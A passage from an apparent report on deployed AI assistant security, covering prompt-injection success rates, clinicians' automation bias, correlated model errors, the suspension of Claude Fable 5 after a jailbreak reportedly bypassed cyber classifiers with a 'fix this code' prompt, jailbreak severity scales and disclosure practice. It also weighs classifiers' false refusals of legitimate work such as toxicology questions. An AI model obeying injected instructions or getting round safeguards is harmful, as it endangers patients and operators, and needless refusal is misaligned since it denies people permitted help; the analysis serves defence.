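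The lack of reports is more reassuring for attacks that victims would notice. A bank would notice missing money, so the lack of reports is fairly good evidence that attackers are not emptying accounts through assistants. It is much weaker evidence about stolen records, which are hard to detect. If operators noticed one theft in ten, three confirmed cases would imply about 30 real ones. Attempts on a typical hospital assistant are probably rare now, but nobody has measured the rate, and it could rise quickly once criminals found a profitable method.

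### Whether attempts succeed

Safeguards have improved for at least some models. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes PIPETTE, a training method that teaches an agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. When its developers tested two small models on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday tasks for agents, off-the-shelf injections succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average. One of the models also completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%, so its safety did not come from refusing them.

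Persistent attackers did better, succeeding on up to 10% of 40 tasks when they kept rewriting their injections for around 250 tries. That is at most four tasks, and all 40 were chosen because the unprotected model was known to be weak on them, so 10% is not an estimate for ordinary use. But the difference between the two results means that an operator can't treat *p* as a fixed property of a model. It also depends on the attacker's persistence, so a thief who spends a week on one hospital has a much better chance than a prankster who leaves a copied phrase on a web page.

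Attempts also take little effort. If a provider makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, an attacker can compensate by sending ten times as many emails, unless someone notices the first few hundred and blocks the sender. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that injection is not a problem that a company can "solve" and then forget. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, found that jailbreaks also still raised the average rate of unsafe responses across eight open models, though not for every model.

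The premise that some attacks still succeed is therefore true, but it is a weak claim. It would still be true if *p* fell by 99%, which would outweigh a large increase in *N*.

### How much bad advice people catch

In the hospital example, the clinician's approval is the main safeguard. Several studies have tested how well doctors catch a model's wrong advice.

In a randomised trial between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six invented cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know each physician's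 group then scored the diagnostic reasoning.

According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the errors. The researchers had altered only half of the cases, so if the groups did equally well on the other half, wrong advice presumably made a correct first choice about 29 percentage points less likely.

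Both groups used ChatGPT, so the trial shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but it does not show that doctors would do better alone. In half of the cases where doctors received advice, that advice contained an error, which is probably far more often than they would normally see. This could bias the result in either direction. A doctor who spots one error may become suspicious of the rest, while one who has seen a hundred good answers in a row may stop checking.

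In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied the mistakes a medical assistant made on its own. They asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions unaided, then let them revise their answers after seeing the assistant's answer and its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

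In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the assistant was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician gave up the right answer. This happened in 15 of the 23 cases where the physician thought at least one source supported the assistant, and in 2 of the 25 where the physician thought none did. These numbers are small, and physicians who already found the assistant's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. The pattern still matters for security because an attacker who plants a false guideline in a hospital's knowledge base can supply both a wrong answer and a source that appears to support it, so a nurse who checks the source will find that it matches the answer.

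*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives a lower figure for experts who used an AI system to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, but the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right. Counted the same way, the 23 reversals in the dermatology study are 3% of 736 decisions. The tissue experts were therefore no better at resisting bad advice, as far as such different tasks can be compared.

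The study in Kenya is the closest to ordinary practice. Physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations in which clinicians had used the tool, and judged that it had made a potentially harmful recommendation in 115. The clinicians had adopted 67 of these recommendations, 25 fully and 42 in part. The share missed is therefore 58%, although "missed" may be unfair to a clinician who adopted the sensible part of a mixed recommendation. Follow-up reviews confirmed that none of the 115 led to an adverse outcome for a patient. An operator that sets *L* at the cost of an injury for every such recommendation would therefore greatly overstate the loss.

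Better design can reduce the share of errors that physicians miss. In a later trial, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the gain may have been as small as 1.4 points or as large as 13.9.

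Sending routine replies without anyone reading them first would raise *u* to 100% for those replies, unless some other check caught the error. The temptation to do this will grow with the number of messages, because drafts save little time if a nurse has to verify every sentence.

### One flaw, many operators

A traffic light based on other models helps only if those models don't make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often they do. They compared how 71 models on one public leaderboard answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the agreement was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

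Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. A hospital that bought both for variety would have gained almost none.

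More recent studies have similar findings. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but correct models were sometimes outvoted. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weaker models from the same company.

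Models that make the same mistakes on exam questions do not necessarily share security flaws, such as falling for the same hidden instruction. However, Maple and colleagues cite early studies in which the same prompts worked against several models. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes one way flaws could spread. Developers often train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and the smaller model may inherit the larger one's weaknesses along with its abilities.

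Operators who use the same hosted model can share a flaw directly. To see the effect, suppose 100 operators each have a 1% chance of being successfully attacked in any given year.

If the chances are independent, the average is one victim a year. About 37% of years have no victim, and years with more than three or four are rare. Ten or more operators suffer an attack in the same year less than once in ten million years.

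Now suppose that all 100 operators use one model and that the only danger is a single flaw in it, which attackers have a 1% chance each year of finding and exploiting everywhere. The average is still one victim a year, but all 100 operators are attacked in one year out of 100 and none in the other 99.

Real operators are somewhere in between, since they share a model but have their own settings and staff. Even a small shared risk makes simultaneous harm much more likely. If a common flaw accounts for only a tenth of each operator's risk, it harms all 100 together about once in a thousand years. That is more than ten thousand times as often as even ten would be harmed together by chance.

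The average loss stays the same only if an attack costs each operator the same amount whether many operators are hit that year or few. This is unlikely for hospitals, because they depend on one another. Suppose an outage costs $1 million when a neighbouring hospital can take the ambulances and $3 million when it can't. The expected loss is about $1 million a year in the independent case and $3 million in the shared one, although the average number of victims is the same. The same applies to an accidental failure or the withdrawal of a model, such as the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

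*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) notes that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified concentration among model providers as a possible source of systemic risk. An individual bank can't see how many other banks depend on its provider, and could do little about it even if it knew. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the same concern about healthcare and education, where a few models also support many applications.

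Using the same model also has advantages, since one repair protects all 100 operators. Many small providers with two security engineers each could easily be less secure than one with 200. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against condemning uniformity based on a quick analogy with crops. They discuss decisions about people, such as hiring, and doubt that using a single algorithm makes it more likely that every employer rejects the same person.

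Kim and colleagues' simulation of hiring suggests that using a variety of models may also help less than expected. Each of 20 imaginary firms ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. Around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas independent random choices would have excluded only 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been poorly qualified, so the difference may not all be error, but buying from several providers does not guarantee independent judgement. A hospital that wants an independent check on doses would do better to use ordinary code and a drug database than a second language model.

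### What would happen without the assistant

The formula counts every loss that involves an assistant, including losses that would have happened anyway. To tell whether assistants make the world more dangerous, we have to subtract those losses.

Wider use adds little risk from jailbreaks that only produce information people can already find easily. If someone tricks a hospital's scribe into explaining how to make methamphetamine, and the same instructions are readily available online, the jailbreak does almost no additional harm. Deploying a thousand more scribes would hardly increase the amount of methamphetamine made, so counting successful jailbreaks would greatly exaggerate the danger. Exceptions include information that is hard to find or assemble, and advice that persuades someone who would never have looked for it.

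The same reasoning does not apply to most prompt injection. A patient's HIV status is not publicly available, and an attacker who adds a false allergy to a record creates a new error. An attacker might have reached the same records with a stolen password, so some of these losses would have happened anyway. But an assistant that reads outsiders' messages gives them a new route to those records.

Estimates of the harm from an assistant's advice should also subtract the harm from mistakes that the people it helps or replaces would make without it. In Kenya, reviewers found safety concerns in 547 (37%) of the 1,469 notes that clinicians wrote before seeing the model's response. The most common problem was unsuitable medication. The model's advice removed or reduced a risk in 118 consultations, while clinicians adopted a harmful recommendation in 67. These counts don't reflect how serious each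 risk was, and nobody was attacking the clinics, but they suggest that taking the tool away could have left patients worse off.

A clerk who misreads a letter in one hospital has no effect on clerks in others, but a flaw in a shared model can affect every hospital that uses it. Suppose that a ministry has 100 hospitals, each with a 3% chance of a serious error a year when staff do the work by hand. Assistants reduce the chance to 1%, but all of the remaining risk comes from one shared flaw that would affect every hospital in the same year. The average falls from three affected hospitals a year to one, but there is now a 1% chance each year that all 100 are affected. When staff did the work by hand, even 20 affected hospitals in the same year would almost never have happened. The ministry may still reasonably prefer the assistants, provided that enough staff can do the work by hand if the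 assistants fail everywhere.

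## How serious is a given jailbreak?

On the evening of 12 June 2026, every user of Claude Fable 5 lost access to it. The US government had learned of a jailbreak and treated it as a threat to national security. Anthropic, the model's provider, thought the jailbreak was minor. The two sides had no common scale for judging how serious it was, and AI companies have since tried to write one.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

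Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Techzine mentions reports that the prompt was simply "fix this code".

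Although Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, it took its findings to the government on the evening of 11 June. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Accounts of the next day differ. An official said the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down and no details of the threat. The government's formal letter arrived between 5 and 6 p.m., and Fable was offline by about 10 p.m.

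In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either version. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

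On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5 again (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Lawyers still disagree about whether export law covers such cases. A Harvard Law Review blog essay discusses whether a provider has "exported" anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Operators therefore have little reason to expect more warning next time.

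### The dispute over severity

Anthropic argued mainly that an attacker would have gained little from the jailbreak. In its statement on the day of the order, it described the finding as a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It then tried Amazon's examples on other models, and three weaker ones (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7) found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit.

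Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

The government never published its full reasoning. One official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models a threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. Another person familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, saying the company had dismissed the bypass as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

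Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what Amazon had obtained from Fable, while the officials seem to have worried about what someone else might obtain next. That worry was reasonable at first, since Fable and Mythos share an underlying model and a simple request had already got past the safeguards. Showing that Haiku can do the same work doesn't resolve the worry, which depends on whether the technique also unlocks the abilities that only Mythos has. Anthropic reports that it did not. The company adds that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the evidence for withdrawing the model was weak, but this is Anthropic's account of its regulator's opinion.

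Customers lost Fable for about two and a half weeks. Anthropic's other models kept working, so many could switch to Opus 4.8. Fable had also been public for only three days, too short for many hospitals or banks to have come to rely on it. Suspending a model they had used for a year would do far more damage. The loss of Mythos may have mattered more at the time because, according to Axios, it weakened the cyber capabilities of allied countries.

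Before re-releasing Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Users had already complained that the first release was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from the older Opus 4.8, so developers who build on Fable have to test both models.

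### Anthropic's draft scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 for findings that are merely informational up to CJS-4 for critical ones, with low, medium and high in between. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rater scores a jailbreak on four axes:

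1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or help that makes experts much faster, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. If an attacker needs expertise to pick the few good answers out of many bad ones, the score is lower.
2. Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
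3. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A published jailbreak gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, gets 0.

The rater adds the four scores to get a provisional level, unless the capability gain is zero. In that case, scoring ends and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

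The rater can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the provider can't fix the jailbreak soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other known weaknesses. The ban on lowering the level makes it harder for a company to play down an embarrassing result, but a company that wants a low score can still get one by judging at the start that the capability gain is zero.

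Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in Log4j, free software that many programs use to keep logs. The flaw let attackers run their own code on a server by getting it to record a short line of text. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, and no other tool or model could have found it, the capability gain would have been large, so the rater would have gone on to the other axes. Breadth might have been 0 if the technique worked only on this flaw. The rater could still have raised the final level, because Anthropic lists a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as a reason for doing so.

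Now imagine that someone uses a jailbreak to make a present-day model find Log4Shell. Every vulnerability scanner already detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but the tools available to everyone else have improved. The rule against lowering a score doesn't prevent the lower rating, because it only limits the rater's discretion within one assessment, and this is a new one.

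Under the draft scale, Amazon's bypass would probably rate CJS-0 or close to it, because much weaker models could do the same work. One party to the dispute had thus written a scale that would have settled it in that party's favour. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is still a sensible way to estimate the harm it adds, but someone other than the provider should probably make the comparison.

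The moving baseline also means that if one company releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' models score as less serious, because attackers have an alternative. The lower score is correct for each jailbreak considered alone. But scores could fall year after year while attackers as a whole became more capable, so an average CJS level would be a poor measure of whether the world was getting safer.

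### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In November 2026, it released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, with comments open until 21 December. The Forum advises against relying on the framework before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It has four components, each scored from 0 to 3:

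| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About as capable as the model would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to guide the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
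| Ease of discovery | Needs very heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components make up a severity score and the other two a likelihood score. The rater adds the two scores to get a final rating from low to critical. For example, a jailbreak might get a model to launch a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops working. Criminals already sell such attacks, so the jailbreak helps an attacker only if it produces a better one.

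Tom's Hardware calls the framework "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft, though it could not confirm that Anthropic helped to write it. One difference is that Anthropic defined the top score for capability gain by comparison with human experts, while the Forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. The Forum's comparison is easier for a provider to test, since the provider can run both versions on the same tasks.

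The Forum also gives capability gain more control over the rating. In the draft, this axis overrides the others only when it is zero, whereas in the new framework it sets both a floor and a ceiling. Under the draft, a public, easy jailbreak with a tiny gain could have scored points on the other axes, and the ceiling presumably stops those points from inflating its rating. Tom's Hardware does not mention an equivalent of Anthropic's rule that a rater may raise a score but not lower it.

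The meaning of a zero score also changes. Anthropic labels it "None" or "Informational". The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, and that companies should deal with it through their usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

The Forum's framework also has wider backing. Techzine complained in the summer that OpenAI was missing from Anthropic's list of partners, and that a standard written by one company could lock in that company's advantage. OpenAI belongs to the Forum, but the Forum's framework could still lock in the advantage of a group of large American companies. Techzine also doubted that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba would follow any such standard.

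### What the score leaves out for a hospital

Both scales measure how much a jailbreak helps someone carry out cyberattacks. In the Korean experiment described earlier, text added to a patient's message led models to recommend thalidomide during pregnancy. A jailbreak with that effect could severely injure a child, but its capability gain and rating would both be zero because it gives an attacker no new ability to break into computers.

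The same is true of most of what Mindgard found in Heidi, the medical scribe. Anthropic's draft explicitly excludes techniques that reveal a system prompt, which the company does not regard as a cybersecurity risk and does not try to prevent. Getting a scribe to diagnose a patient doesn't help anyone attack a network either. Anthropic's cyber classifiers also don't cover fraud without malware, although a bank might consider it the main danger.

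A hospital can also misread a high score. A critical jailbreak might make a model write excellent malware, but an attacker could not run that malware inside the hospital through an assistant that can only draft replies to patients. The hospital could still lose the assistant if the provider or the government withdrew the model. A CJS-4 rating may therefore be a better guide to the risk to an operator's service than to the risk to its patients.

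An older score covers more subjects but has a similar gap. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates techniques from 0 to 10 using four fractions:

Score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*)

*V* is the share of vendors affected, *M* the share of models, *R* the share of test subjects to which an attacker can adapt the technique, and *F* how faithfully the output fulfils the prohibited request. In 0DIN's example, a technique affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and has a fidelity of 80%. Its score is 6.95.

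A jailbreak might work perfectly on the one model a hospital uses, but on no other model and no subject except drug advice. With the same numbers of vendors and models, it would score 10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 1) = 3.65. The score would be low, even if every answer the jailbreak produced could kill a patient, because the technique applies so narrowly.

Microsoft's advice is closer to what an operator needs. Kumari reports that the company recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or an automated action, rather than by the jailbreak technique. A hospital following this advice would rate a jailbreak separately for each use of the assistant.

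The same jailbreak of the same model can be more or less serious depending on how the model is used. For example, a malicious browser extension might add text to patients' messages that makes a model recommend twice the normal dose of a drug. This hardly matters if the model runs the hospital's canteen chatbot, since few people would ask that chatbot about their medicines. It matters more if the model drafts replies for a nurse, and the rating then depends on whether the nurse or a piece of software checks the dose. It deserves the highest rating of the three if the hospital sends replies automatically, because the patient may be the only person who could notice the error before taking the drug.

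To rate how serious a jailbreak is for its own deployment, the hospital would need to know who can trigger it, which records and tools the assistant can reach, how bad the worst plausible result is, and whether someone would catch it before the harm became irreversible. The provider can't supply most of this. The hospital also needs to know what the technique does and whether it works on its version of the model, and the provider often knows this first. A useful rating would have to combine both kinds of information, and the hospital would have to redo it whenever it gave the assistant a new tool.

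Organisations rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* identifies as the model for Anthropic's draft. CVSS lets an organisation adjust a published score to reflect how much the affected system matters to it. A jailbreak scale could allow the same adjustment, but a hospital would need to be able to raise a score even when the published score is zero.

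There are still good reasons to keep the main scales narrow. A provider that receives hundreds of reports has to decide quickly which to fix first, and it can't study every hospital that uses its model. Security experts can compare a jailbreak with public hacking tools, but there is no equally clear baseline for bad medical advice. A combined scale would also require raters to decide how many poisoned patients are as bad as a power cut. Finally, the big developers have already committed to managing cyber risk. All members of the Frontier Model Forum name advanced cyber threats as a key risk in their safety frameworks, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), so a cyber scale fits decisions they already have to make.

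These reasons are convincing as long as nobody takes a score of zero to mean that the jailbreak is safe. A hospital manager who sees "CJS-0: Informational" in a supplier's report could easily make that mistake, and the Forum's warning about zeros will help only if it appears with the score.

### How researchers report jailbreaks

A rating is of little use if the people who could fix a jailbreak never hear about it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who have both reported jailbreaks to AI companies, argue that researchers often have nowhere safe to report one. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or had no such programme.

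Google's users can mark a response as unsafe with a thumbs-down button, but they can't describe the technique that produced it. Google says it doesn't run a disclosure programme because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper e-mailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

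OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign agreements that forbid them to discuss their findings without permission, even after the company has fixed the problem. Some secrecy is necessary, because a published jailbreak can help criminals until the provider blocks it. Permanent secrecy is harder to justify, and it leaves researchers unsure whether they may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

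Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that companies themselves grade the reports, usually by unpublished criteria, and have a reason to understate the results. A published scale would make grades easier to challenge but wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, so they want an independent expert to hear appeals.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise the channel that Anthropic opened for cyber jailbreaks after the Fable suspension. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may tell other affected companies what they found, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. However, the channel covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to government pressure, since Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons is still closed.

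For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. It would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, warn all affected AI companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and let the researcher publish after a limited period. Software security has had a similar institution, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends it reports about AI systems. With such a process, Anthropic and the government might have received Amazon's evidence at the same time, along with an independent estimate of how serious it was.

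The proposal doesn't include a warning for operators during the secrecy period. A hospital would usually hear of a jailbreak when the researcher published it, by which time the provider should have fixed the model. This is acceptable if the provider can fix the fault. But if the hospital has to fix it, for instance by adding a dose check or stopping automatic replies, its patients remain exposed during those weeks. The hospital could ask for earlier warning in its contract with the provider. It would also need its own address for reports of faults in its assistant rather than in the model.

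## What safeguards remove and what they leave

The provider, the developer and the operator each install some of an assistant's safeguards. The table lists them in roughly the order they apply to a request.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it leaves | Who can install it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Plain requests for prohibited help | Jailbreaks, and injected requests that look harmless | Mostly the provider | Some refusals of harmless requests |
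| Classifiers on input and output | Many jailbreaks on the topics they cover | Text that reads as ordinary, and all other topics | Provider or developer | False refusals and extra computing |
| Access control before retrieval | Disclosure of records the user may not open | Theft of records the user may open | Developer and operator | Upkeep of permissions, less complete answers |
| Least privilege for tools | Actions the task doesn't need | Misuse of the remaining tools | Developer and operator | Fewer features |
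| Separation of untrusted content | New actions that injected text would start | False content in permitted actions | Developer | Some ordinary tasks fail |
| Human approval | Actions that look wrong | Actions that look right | Operator | Staff time |
| Logging and monitoring | Slow or repeated attacks | A quick attack that works the first time | All three | Storage, staff and a new collection of sensitive data |

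### Refusal training

Refusal training comes with the model, so the hospital doesn't have to add it. It blocks direct requests for instructions on making a nerve agent, but not requests worded in ways the training missed. Providers also train models to prioritize the system prompt over user messages, and user messages over outside text. Zhou and colleagues describe two methods, StruQ and SecAlign, that use reserved symbols to separate instructions from data and train the model to ignore commands in the data. Neither method guarantees that the model will ignore them.

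Developers can rarely do this kind of training themselves. An exception is Jatmo, in which a developer trains a model that has never learned to follow instructions to do a single task, such as summarising referral letters. An attacker who hides a command in a letter then can't exploit a learned tendency to follow instructions. But a hospital would need a separate model for every task.

The hospital also cannot assume that an updated assistant will refuse everything the earlier version refused. The British government's *AI Insights* warns that tests and safeguards rarely transfer fully from one model version or vendor to another.

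### Where to set the threshold

A typical classifier scores each request by how dangerous it looks and blocks those that score above a threshold. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. With a high threshold, the classifier catches 80 of them and blocks 0.1% of the harmless requests, or about 100. With a lower threshold, it might catch 95 but block 2% of the harmless requests, or about 2,000. Lowering the threshold therefore stops 15 more harmful requests but wrongly blocks about 1,900 more harmless ones. That may be justified if the 15 requests are for help making a biological weapon, but not if they are for mildly offensive jokes.

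Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers strict enough to block even requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this band of probably harmless requests the "safety margin" and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Because the classifier also blocks a margin of harmless requests, a jailbreak may only get an answer that was harmless all along. At the end of June, Anthropic put every reported jailbreak of Fable in this minor category. A wider margin should lead to more reported jailbreaks, since more requests are blocked, but a smaller share of those jailbreaks will matter.

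False refusals can be rare on average. Zhou and colleagues report that more than 3,000 hours of attempts against a prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers produced no universal jailbreak (a single technique that works on most prohibited requests). An improved version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but needed 23.7% more computing. The two results come from different versions, so they don't prove that one classifier was that robust with so small an increase in refusals.

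### Who gets refused by mistake

An increase of 0.38 percentage points in the refusal rate means 380 more refusals per 100,000 requests. These fall mainly on people whose ordinary work resembles what the provider wants to prevent. Hardly anyone would notice them if they were spread evenly, but a poison centre that sent 1,000 of those requests and received all the extra refusals would lose answers to 38% of its requests.

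Independent tests of Fable provide some evidence of this concentration. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how these tests counted Fable's refusals as failures. Its overall score fell only to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August it retrained the classifier, which in its own tests cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model, Claude Opus 5, by about 85%. Many questions about symptoms and lab results now reach Fable. Questions that Anthropic considers dual-use, including those about toxicology, still go to Opus 5.

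A nurse on a poison-control line could therefore face much the same problem as the toxicologist whose assistant refused to discuss a lethal dose. If she asks Fable how much weedkiller is dangerous to a child and the classifier treats this as toxicology, Opus 5 answers instead. That answer may be good enough, but her employer may have tested only Fable. If a product refuses outright, she has to look elsewhere while the child's parents wait. A poisoner who gets the same refusal has far more time than she does to reword the question.

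A user should at least be able to see when a safeguard has been triggered. Anthropic initially hid the Fable safeguards that applied to work on developing advanced language models. It later decided to make them visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

Safeguards can block a network defender at a water company by mistake or by design. Suppose she finds a suspicious program on a pump controller and asks Fable to help analyze it. Anthropic counts such work as benign, so a refusal would be an error that a better classifier could fix. She then wants to test whether the company's other controllers are vulnerable to the same attack. Anthropic classes security tests of industrial control systems as high-risk and intends to block them until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust, so a more accurate classifier would refuse this request more reliably.

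A biologist with a legitimate request needs a way to prove who she is. Anthropic has started the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified professionals looser safeguards on several models. Verification is probably the only good way to handle requests that are innocent from one person and dangerous from another, but it also makes a verified person's login more valuable to steal.

### What the assistant may read and do

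A jailbreak cannot make a model reveal a record that never entered its prompt. An application can check permissions before it searches, so that a clerk who asks about his neighbours' antidepressants sees only what his own login would show him. The developer has to build this check, and the operator has to keep the permissions correct, which is tedious in a hospital where staff change wards every few months.

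The check would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was entitled to see everything that Copilot retrieved for the attacker. A narrower rule would help more. When the nurse answers a patient's message, the application could retrieve only that patient's records. An attacker who poses as a new patient and hides instructions in a message could then obtain only the records in his own file. But the assistant could no longer find a similar case or notice that the patient's sister had the same reaction to a drug.

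The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to give an assistant the fewest tools and permissions it needs, and read-only access where possible. For example, an assistant that drafts replies does not need to be able to delete records. Some risk remains when the assistant needs a tool that an attacker could misuse. If its job is to queue repeat prescriptions, an attacker may still get it to queue the wrong item from the patient's list.

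The Centre also recommends limiting spending and the number of tool calls. These limits are crude, but the research literature offers little else against attacks that run up a bill or slow an assistant down. None of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues reviewed addresses such attacks.

### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

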